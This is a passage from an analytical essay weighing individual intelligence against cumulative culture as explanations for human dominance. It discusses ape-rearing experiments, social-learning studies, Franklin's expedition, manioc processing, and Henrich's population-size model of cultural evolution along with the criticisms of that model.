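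Timing is a more serious problem for the inference. By Herculano-Houzel's estimates, Neanderthals and their predecessor *Homo heidelbergensis* already had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern human range. Like the long delay before farming and industry, this suggests that a large brain wasn't enough by itself, so tripling the number of neurons again might not produce another leap.

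### Apes raised among people

Giving an ape a human upbringing is a more direct way to find out what the brain contributes. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried this in 1931 and described the results in *The Ape and the Child* (1933). According to Smithsonian magazine, Winthrop Kellogg had long been interested in children who grew up without human contact. He knew it would be wrong to abandon a child in the wilderness, so he did the reverse and brought an infant ape into a human home.

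Time's *Science: Babe & Ape* reports that Gua, a chimpanzee of seven and a half months, lived in a Florida bungalow with the Kelloggs' ten-month-old son Donald and followed the same routine. The Kelloggs tested the pair for twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Gizmodo reports that Gua was better at physical tasks, such as getting a cookie down from a string. The two began level on problem-solving tests and Donald gradually pulled ahead, though *Animal & Human Language* notes that Gua was exceptionally good at learning by imitation. She never learned to speak. Donald was also slow to talk, and he began to copy the barks Gua made when hungry.

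The Kelloggs stopped after nine months. According to Time, they found that Gua behaved like a child except where "the structure of her body and brain prevented her". That is a broad conclusion to draw from an animal less than a year and a half old, and the experiment couldn't show how much she would eventually have developed.

Later projects lasted longer. Nim, a chimpanzee born in 1973, spent nearly four years with a team led by the psychologist Herbert Terrace of Columbia University. He lived with people in New York, and dozens of teachers taught him American Sign Language. He learned about 125 signs and often produced several in a row. Terrace at first hoped these strings were simple sentences, but the longer ones mostly repeated the same few signs. The longest had sixteen signs and used only "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". When the team reviewed its videotapes, it found that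 Nim was often copying what his teacher had just signed. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim had not learned to make sentences. Critics blamed the large number of teachers and the drill-like lessons, so Nim's failure alone doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could do better.

Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025 aged 44, got much further. He picked up his first keyboard symbols while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother, and he learned to follow spoken English. A 1993 study tested him at age eight on more than 600 spoken instructions, and he did better than a two-year-old child (Rott, 2026, *A study of a remarkable bonobo named Kanzi*).

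Kanzi, a bonobo, was still surprising researchers late in his life. The cognitive scientists Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one cup, and asked him where the juice was. He pointed to the right cup 68% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. They didn't reward him for correct answers in these trials. The philosopher Kristin Andrews told Texas Public Radio in *An ape, a tea party — and the ability to imagine* (2026) that this kind of imagination is useful because it lets an animal play out possibilities before it decides. In another experiment, described in Smithsonian magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*, Kanzi and two other bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often when their human partner hadn't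 seen where it went.

These abilities suggest that apes have at least the beginnings of the mental models in Pinker's theory. But Kanzi had lived among people for decades, and his language stayed roughly at a toddler's level. A human child with the same exposure would have spoken fluently by five. The lack of a human voice can't fully explain this gap, because Nim had signs and Kanzi had a keyboard. So human culture isn't enough to give an ape human powers, and something about the human brain must make a difference.

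Ross (2018), in *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, objects to inferring a lack of intelligence from such results. Apes who learn some language use it to ask for things and not to tell stories or defend opinions, but they may not care about stories. Humans don't keep records of all their neighbours' scents, and a dog might conclude from this that we are stupid. This is a fair warning against underestimating what apes can do, but it does less to explain their lack of power, because an ape with no interest in passing on what it knows is in much the same position as an ape that can't.

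### Reasoning, or a gift for learning from others?

The apes' limits suggest that culture alone doesn't explain human power. Researchers in cultural evolution accept this, since a brain has to be able to absorb culture before culture can make anyone powerful. The important disagreement is about whether the ability that made the difference was general reasoning, which would help with any new problem, or a more specialised gift for language and for copying others. If it was reasoning, a better reasoner might repeat humanity's rise on its own, whereas a gift for copying is of little use without knowledgeable people to learn from.

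The cases of Gua, Nim and Kanzi can't settle this, because a child outdoes them in both respects. Nim struggled with sentences, which suggests that the difference lies in language. Donald copied Gua's food calls, which suggests that human children readily imitate those around them, though Gua was also a good imitator. Studies that test young children and apes on the same social and physical problems address the question more directly.

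*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that other species have weaker forms of most of the abilities researchers once thought uniquely human, such as teaching and understanding what others know. It argues that humans evolved stronger forms because their ancestors already depended on know-how from other people. Human intelligence would then be partly a result of culture, which makes it even harder to choose between the two as explanations for human dominance.

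Chimpanzees also seem to match humans on some purely individual tasks. The best-known example is a memory test at Kyoto University, where Inoue and Matsuzawa trained six chimpanzees to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did far better at this than university students. Matsuzawa later suggested that humans can do without such a memory because they have language, VOA reported.

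However, Ayumu had practised a great deal, while the students hadn't practised at all. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on the task, and both substantially outperformed Ayumu. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins quotes their complaint that the original claim had been "widely and uncritically repeated" despite this basic mistake. Two students are a small sample, but they are enough to show that humans can beat Ayumu's score.

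Chimpanzees' short-term memory may still be close to ours. The Conversation describes a task in which chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. If humans have no great advantage in short-term memory, the difference in power must come from other mental abilities or from what people learn.

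The mistake in the Kyoto comparison favoured the chimpanzee, but most comparisons between apes and people favour the human. An adult human has decades of practice at counting, reading symbols and solving puzzles that other people invented. Raising an ape in a human home removes some of this advantage. To remove all of it, researchers would have to test people who had never learned anything from anyone, the experiment Kellogg knew he couldn't do.

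## The case for accumulated culture

The best-known reply to Pinker's theory is *The cultural niche* (2011), by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, three researchers in cultural evolution. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they think "none of us is nearly smart enough" to work out alone everything a person needs to know to live in even one habitat. They argue that people could settle almost every habitat on land because they had cumulative culture. Henrich made the same case at book length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

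If Pinker is right, techniques work because somebody figured out how to make them work, and that understanding spreads along with the technique. Boyd and colleagues' theory predicts instead that people will often depend on techniques they can't explain, and will improve them anyway.

### How know-how builds up

When one person solves a problem, others can copy the answer with little effort. Boyd and colleagues argue that if saving effort were the only benefit of copying, it would leave the population no better off.

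Suppose a technique suited to local conditions is worth 10 and the effort of working it out alone takes away 3, so anyone who does this ends up with 7. The first copiers get nearly 10, because they copy people who have just studied the local conditions. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, people increasingly copy other copiers, and more of what they pick up suits conditions that have since changed. Copying stops spreading when it is worth only 7. By then everyone gets 7, just as they would if nobody copied.

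So copying must also help people find better techniques. One way is by letting them be selective about when to think for themselves. A hunter who happens to see how ice changes colour before it breaks can learn from that, and people who never see it can copy her.

Copying also lets small improvements add up. A small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, whereas a large one usually ruins it. Someone who copies a decent bow can start improving it straight away, while someone who starts from nothing might spend a lifetime getting to a decent bow, and her improvements would be lost when she died if nobody copied them.

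Finally, people can choose whom to copy. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours. It is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew along its back. You copy all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. The next year you copy a better way of shaping the wood from a hunter in another village. You now have a better bow than your uncle or the hunter, without having invented anything or known which features mattered.

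Culture accumulates only if people copy accurately enough that improvements don't disappear faster than new ones arrive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this build-up the "ratchet effect", after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way. Populations can still lose improvements, though, especially if they are small or isolated.

Boyd and colleagues give an example from West Greenland. Inuit hunters there used to paddle hard at their prey and throw a harpoon over the bow. When they got guns, the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, half under water, to imitate the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied him. They were embarrassed by how crude their plates were and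 hid them below the waterline, which turned out to keep the kayak steady. Fifty years of small changes then produced the modern kayak keel.

Nobody designed the final version, and the most important step was a lucky accident. But Reimer knew exactly what problem he was trying to solve and had a sensible idea of how to solve it. The story fits the accumulated culture explanation better than the intelligence explanation, but reasoning also played a part.

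### Toddlers, apes and puzzle boxes

The cases of Gua, Nim and Kanzi left open whether humans' advantage lies in reasoning or in learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The tests included physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, and social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

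Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tests right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tests, the children scored about 74% and the apes around 35%. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's team argued these results don't support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They proposed instead that humans have a special set of social skills, which children use to learn everything else from the people around them.

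This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the culture reading, but it has problems. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and nearly adult, whereas the children were toddlers with more than a decade of mental development ahead of them. A tie at those ages is little evidence of how adults would compare. The apes also had to read the social signals of another species, since the experimenters were human.

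The tests may not be sensitive enough either. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to apes' on the tests. Ravens have done about as well as apes on a similar set. If animals with such different brains get similar scores, the physical tests may be failing to detect real differences in reasoning, including differences between children and chimpanzees.

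The children's social skills may themselves be partly learned. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis based on the helplessness of human babies. A young chimpanzee can soon go off and explore, but a human baby has to stay where its parents put it and spends months watching them. This early experience may train humans to learn from others for the rest of their lives.

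Other experiments have directly tested how faithfully children copy. In studies that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box using both necessary and plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones. Copying everything is the safer policy when a learner can't tell which steps matter, although the chimpanzees look more sensible in this case.

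Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups could build on what they had already learned. They gave a puzzle box to groups of children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin had reached it after 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

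The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of their stickers. Those who received more of this help got further. Dean's team concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity helped the children to succeed. But the evidence is a correlation, and a group that is good at opening the box will also have more to teach. The chimpanzees may also have had trouble giving up a method that already got them food. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) point out that accurate copying only helps individuals who are willing to abandon what they did before.

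### Improving a wheel without understanding it

The most direct test of whether people need to understand a technology to improve it used a wheel on a sloping track. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and colleagues (2019) asked people to make the wheel roll down faster by moving four weights along its spokes. The participants worked in chains of five, and each person received results from the one before.

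Two things affect the wheel's speed, according to CNRS, France's national research organisation. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a high centre of mass at the start makes it accelerate faster. To test whether participants understood this, the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels, five for each principle, and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but people's understanding didn't improve. In another version, participants could also pass on their theories about how the wheel worked, but Derex and colleagues found that this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most people came up with a simple theory about one of the two principles, and those who inherited such a theory tried fewer arrangements.

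The experiment shows that improvement without understanding is possible, but it is less clear whether this is normal. François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes the conflicting results and calls the role of causal understanding a matter of debate.

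The wheel is also unusually easy to improve without understanding how it works, because it has only four moving parts and participants learn exactly how fast it went after every attempt. A bow-maker who changes the wood and the arrows in the same season gets much less useful feedback. In the basket-making experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, reasoning about cause and effect seemed to matter a good deal. People who had never made a basket had to plan one, and those working alone had to work out why their first attempts failed.

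ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood studied the question outside the laboratory. They worked with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who depend on bows for much of their food. They interviewed skilled bow-makers about the trade-offs in bow design, then compared the answers with engineers' findings. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* quotes Harris as saying that "a complete causal understanding is not necessary", but he also found important features of the bows and arrows that were more likely to depend on causal knowledge.

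This result is more moderate than the one from the wheel, and it seems more believable. If anything, interviews underestimate what craftsmen understand, since a skilled maker may know how wood will bend without being able to explain it. The Hadza study suggests that people improve their tools with a partial understanding of how the tools work, and that both individual reasoning and inherited designs contribute.

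### Franklin's men

Boyd and colleagues think the repeated strandings of European explorers are a natural experiment on how far intelligence gets people without local know-how. The explorers often starved in places where other people lived comfortably. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes such parties failing to hunt, find water or make shelter where local people had done so for centuries.

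The most famous case is Sir John Franklin's expedition to find the Northwest Passage, which left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Boyd and colleagues call it the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the crew left the ships and tried to walk to safety. All 129 men died. Boyd writes in *Culture* that most died of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years.

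The Inuit knew far more than a sailor was likely to work out in one winter. They made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots using needles that made holes smaller than the thread. They had no wood to burn, so they heated their snow houses by burning seal fat in stone lamps. To catch a seal, they had to find its breathing hole under the snow, put a bit of down over the opening and wait in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

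The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He went looking for the Netsilik, the local Inuit, and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs. His crew survived and completed the passage.

Historians disagree about why Franklin's men died. Many once blamed lead from badly sealed food tins, which could have left the crew too ill to hunt. The case would tell us less about know-how if lead had been decisive, but Treena Swanston and colleagues examined the men's bones in 2018 and found little support for the idea that it was.

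There are better reasons for caution. Boyd and colleagues say the men had two years to use their intelligence, but for most of that time they had ship's food and little reason to learn to hunt seals. When they came ashore in April 1848, 105 were left. The Inuit of the region lived in small groups because a single place couldn't feed many people, so 105 men might have starved even if they had known how to hunt, whereas Amundsen's party numbered seven. Boyd and colleagues also point out that the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", but that harbour is on the south-east coast, and Franklin's ships got stuck off the north-west, where there was much less game.

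Even with these qualifications, the comparison with Amundsen is persuasive. His men weren't cleverer than Franklin's, but they had the Netsilik to teach them. The comparison refutes the claim that human intelligence alone lets people live anywhere, though it doesn't show that intelligence matters little, because a chimpanzee couldn't have learned to sew waterproof boots from the Netsilik.

### Bitter manioc

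Manioc, also called cassava, is a root crop from South America. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make these safe to eat. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the starch, fibre and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the starch and fibre for another two days before baking them.

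Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves small amounts of cyanide that can damage the thyroid and nerves over years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that the harmful amounts can be too small to taste. A clever person who tested each step for herself would probably conclude that most of them were pointless, and could easily stop after boiling to save several days of work. Henrich argues that families stay healthy because they follow the tradition without asking what each step is for.

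Henrich supports this with what happened in Africa. Portuguese traders brought manioc there from the Americas some 400 years ago, but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

The chemistry is not in dispute, but people who process bitter manioc generally know that the raw root is poisonous, so they understand what the work is for even if they can't explain every step. African farmers also developed effective methods, such as soaking the roots for several days. Outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis that doctors link to cyanide in manioc, have often come during drought or war, or when people shortened the soaking to sell the crop sooner. The outbreaks support Henrich's point that the danger of a shortcut is hard to see, but the African methods show that people outside the Amazon could also find ways to make the root safe. Since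 nobody recorded how the Amazonian method began, we don't know how much of it came from trial and error and how much from careful observation.

Another objection is that copying without understanding fails when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of someone who can no longer get her usual materials. To adapt the technique, she will often need to know why it worked. This seems right, and it may be one reason people explain things to each other.

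Food taboos in Fiji are better documented, because researchers could ask people about them. Many fish and other sea animals in the Fijian diet contain toxins that are especially dangerous during pregnancy. Women in the communities studied avoid the same species while pregnant or breastfeeding but, according to Boyd and colleagues, give quite different reasons. They seem to learn the taboos from prestigious women, and the taboos reduce poisoning whatever the women believe about them.

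Copying also spreads useless or harmful practices, as Boyd and colleagues acknowledge. People who follow a recipe without knowing why it works can't easily tell a step that prevents poisoning from one that does nothing.

### What bees and chimpanzees can learn

In 2011 Boyd and colleagues could find no convincing case of animals gradually building up complex behaviour that an individual couldn't learn alone. Animals did have traditions. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to clean them, and within a decade macaques were washing them in seawater between bites. But a clever macaque could have come up with this alone. Some researchers went further, arguing that apes never copy know-how from each other. On this view, a chimpanzee that sees others cracking nuts may become interested in nuts and stones, but it works out the technique for itself.

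Two studies published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built boxes with sugar water inside. To open one, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward by itself. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even training a bee was difficult. The researchers had to put a reward under the blue tab at first and then gradually remove it.

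They then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside trained ones, and five learned to open the box. All five had partners that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. The successful bees may therefore have followed closely behind their partners and so made the same movement, which is a simpler process than imitation. The researchers also admit that one bee in a million might solve the box alone.

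At a sanctuary in Zambia, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop in the ball and push the drawer back. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, although each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Within two months, 14 others had learned from watching, each after seeing at least nine successful attempts. The more successes a chimpanzee saw, the sooner it tended to learn.

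The researchers couldn't tell whether the chimpanzees copied the whole technique or only learned which objects mattered and where to use them. Chimpanzees have had less success learning harder skills. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees from the same sanctuary didn't learn to make stone tools even when people showed them how.

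Still, the two studies make it hard to maintain that only humans can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves, but they don't show that other species accumulate know-how as humans do. In each study, a single skill passed from a trained animal to others, and none of them improved it. More importantly, humans invented both techniques, and in the wild the bees and chimpanzees would have had nobody to invent them.

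This suggests that copying may not be the main thing animals lack. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which string-pulling spread from one knowledgeable bumblebee to most of a colony's foragers, although almost no bee could discover it alone. They argue that researchers have focused too much on social learning and too little on the abilities that produce new ideas, such as exploration, persistence and reasoning by analogy. Singh's co-authors include Maxime Derex, who led the wheel experiment, and Edwin van Leeuwen, who led the chimpanzee study, so their view that social learning isn't enough carries more weight than the same objection from Pinker's side.

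### Culture that keeps going

If other animals can copy well and sometimes build on what they copy, something else must explain why human culture has gone so much further. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents affect their offspring without changing their DNA. These are epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes are switched on and off, and parental effects, such as the resources a mother provides. They conclude that gradual accumulation and accurate transmission both occur outside humans, so neither can explain human dominance.

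One of Morgan and Feldman's examples is humpback whale song, which spreads between groups and becomes more complex over time, as ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) explains. But they think that every non-human system eventually runs into limits and stops developing. Human culture is open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of things. In Morgan's words, quoted by SciTechDaily, "it never has to stop". *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already suggested that open-endedness might be what sets human culture apart.

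The proposal fits the facts better than the older claim that only humans accumulate culture. Whale songs can get longer but remain songs, whereas people who made better stone blades eventually had descendants who made metal ones and then machine tools. But the proposal is hard to test, because nobody can observe that a process will never stop. For most of the past, human technology would also have looked as if it had stopped advancing. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years, and an observer during that time would have had little reason to think their culture was more open-ended than a chimpanzee's.

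Calling human culture open-ended also describes the difference without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that open-ended culture may depend on demanding mental abilities, including setting new goals, building complex ideas from simpler ones and reasoning by analogy. Pinker's theory relies on similar abilities. If the suggestion is right, human know-how kept growing partly because of how individual humans think.

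## Group size and the growth of know-how

People everywhere have much the same mental abilities, but their technologies have differed enormously. When Europeans began arriving in Tasmania in the eighteenth century, the islanders' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, attributed the difference to the number of people who could learn from one another. He argued that a population that becomes too small or too isolated will gradually lose its most difficult techniques, even if its members are as intelligent as anyone else.

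This would strongly support the culture reading, because a population could gain or lose a lot of power while its members' intelligence stayed the same.

### Henrich's model

Suppose a group of people try to learn a skill, such as making nets, by copying the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most do worse than she did, because they miss details or misunderstand what they see. But they make different mistakes, and occasionally a mistake or an experiment turns out to be an improvement. This happens more often in larger groups.

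Henrich turned the idea into a formula using two quantities. α (alpha) is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, and β (beta) is how much the copies vary. He assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The change in average skill then follows in three steps:

1. The best of N people is, on average, β × ln N above the population's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Larger populations have better experts because they are more likely to include someone exceptional.
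2. The average copy falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. The most common shortfall is α, but the long tail of good results makes the average a little better than that. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve.)
3. The new mean is the old mean plus the expert's lead, minus the loss in copying.

So in each generation:

change in mean skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

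Skill stays level when this equals zero, which happens when the number of learners is:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

With more learners than N* the skill improves, and with fewer it declines. The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. Here is what the formula gives for an easier skill and a harder one:

| | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to keep the skill (N*) | About 616 | About 4,550 |
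| Chance that one learner surpasses the expert | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +0.49β | −1.5β |
| Change per generation with 5,000 learners | +2.1β | +0.09β |

A population with 1,000 learners would therefore keep getting better at the easier skill while it lost the harder one.

Because of the logarithm, extra people matter less than the model's reputation suggests. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β per generation, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. More accurate copying is a much easier way to get the same result, since reducing α by one β does as much as multiplying the population by 2.7. But some variation is essential, because if everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and the skill would never change.

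N also counts only people who can learn from one another, so a small band that often meets its neighbours can have a larger N than a country of villages that never meet. In Henrich's version, everyone can learn from the best person in the whole population, which is unrealistic when the population is large. The model in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) limits each learner to a small circle of acquaintances. Total population size then had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions, and the size of the circle and the accuracy of copying usually mattered more.

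### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago rising seas flooded the land they had crossed, and the Tasmanians had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived.

The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost technology during this time. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had vanished across the island by 3,800 years ago, although fish had probably been the second most important source of meat. Early European visitors wrote that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish. By then the Tasmanians also had no barbed spears, boomerangs, nets or sewn winter clothing, though they may never have had some of these. Their stone tools,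 meanwhile, gradually improved.

The model predicts this pattern after a fall in N, with easy skills improving and hard ones declining. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich left out children, assumed men and women learned different skills, and arrived at 800 to 1,000 learners. That is enough for the easier skill in the table but not for the harder one.

However, nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so if a tool survived, a supporter of the model can always say afterwards that it must have been easy to copy.

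Other researchers have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up some techniques for good reasons. Grease and ochre may protect skin from cold and rain better than clothing does, and seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is colder and people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. The people there had bows, nets, sewn capes and bark canoes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison is the most convincing part of Henrich's case because it makes it hard to attribute everything the Tasmanians lacked to the climate.

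The losses themselves are in dispute. One archaeologist has argued that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, and that a cold-climate coastal people who never learned to fish would be just as puzzling. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes a review of the archaeology that raises a more serious problem. According to the review, the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. If the review is right, the losses don't fit the model, which predicts that the hardest techniques are lost first.

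The timing is also hard to fit to the model. Bone tools lasted for more than 6,000 years, or about 250 generations, after the island was isolated. The model can produce such a slow decline only if the skill started at a very high level or the population was just below the threshold.

### Counting tools in the Pacific

Comparing many populations is a better test than studying one island's history. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island populations around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd chose islands because the sea limits how much people can learn from their neighbours. They counted the tools and the working parts of each one. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16, according to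 a newspaper column by the journalist Matt Ridley.

Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools were more complex. The smallest population, about 1,100 people on Malekula, had 13 kinds, and the largest, 275,000 people in Hawaii, had 71. Hawaii had roughly 250 times as many people but only five or six times as many kinds of tools, so the effect of population was real but weak, much as one would expect if it depended on the logarithm of population. There were also large exceptions, such as Yap, which had more than twice as many kinds of tools as the Trobriand Islands despite having fewer people.

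Ten groups are a small sample, and cause and effect could run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people. Read (2012) re-examined the evidence from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* and rejected the link. The main alternative is the risk hypothesis, that people make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt is more likely to mean starvation. According to *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), all the data on hunter-gatherers support this explanation and count against Henrich's. The Inuit fit the risk hypothesis well, because they lived in small, scattered groups and had some of the most intricate hunting equipment of any foragers.

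The effect of population size on toolmaking may differ between foragers and farmers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Mark Collard and colleagues studied 40 farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many tools a society had and 39% of the variation in their complexity. But according to *Tool use as adaptation*, Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013) found in *Risk, mobility or population size?* that environmental risk was a better predictor than population size among hunter-gatherers in western North America. Collard is one of the leading critics of Henrich's explanation, which makes his positive result for farmers more persuasive.

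### The 2016 dispute

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenged both the models and the evidence for them in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Henrich and eight others, including Boyd and Derex, replied later that year in a letter with a long appendix.

One objection is that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents and don't seek out the best expert. In simulations by Vaesen's team, population size made no difference when people learned only from their parents or only copied the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointed out that the 2004 paper had already dealt with this. If only a fraction p of learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents, skill changes at p times the original rate, but the threshold N* stays the same. The link with population size disappears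 only if p is zero.

This answer is a little weaker than it looks, because the calculation assumes that children copy their parents perfectly. If they lost as much in copying their parents as in copying an expert, the threshold would rise, but not very far, since any improvement would still come from the expert's pupils. If a quarter of learners copied the expert, for example, the population would need to be at most about four times as large.

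There is also good evidence that p is above zero. When researchers asked the Aka, foragers in central Africa, where they had learned their skills, most named a parent. But Aka boys also learn from great elephant hunters, and the Aka can't all have learned to use the crossbow from their parents, because they took it up only recently. Henrich and colleagues think that people generally learn the basics at home, then copy someone else who is clearly better. They are more likely to meet such a person in a larger population.

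The critics had also questioned what counts as complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defined complexity by how much a technology's parts depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues reply that the link to population size reappeared even in that model when learners copied the best person available. They also note that Vaesen himself had replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution in 2012 and still got Henrich's general result.

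The argument over data is harder to settle. Vaesen's team counted six studies that found no link between population and technology and two that did. Henrich and colleagues answer that several of the six used the same unreliable population figures. One Californian group, the North Foothills Yokuts, had 360 people according to those figures and 3,900 according to another source. The studies also treated groups as separate when they were in close contact. Nine of the groups were Shoshone communities, who intermarried and held rituals together, and the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the kinds of tools in American cities and expecting bigger cities to have more.

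Another problem with the forager studies is that they cover a narrow range of group sizes, mostly from about a hundred to a few thousand people, whereas the farming societies ranged from a few thousand to tens of millions. An effect that depends on the logarithm of population would be much easier to detect among the farmers.

The reply shows that the negative studies were poor tests, but it also makes the theory difficult to refute. Nobody can measure how many people shared know-how in past societies, so if that number is what matters, a supporter can explain away almost any negative result. Henrich and colleagues also deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little depends on it. That may be true of the theory as a whole, but the model was built to explain the Tasmanian case, and the critics had argued that Tasmania's archaeology contradicts the model.

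The dispute extends to much earlier periods. Henrich suggested that group size and sociability, rather than genes for greater intelligence, may explain why *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals had different technologies. But Leiden University's account of the critics' findings, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), says that no data show that modern human behaviour emerged while populations were growing.

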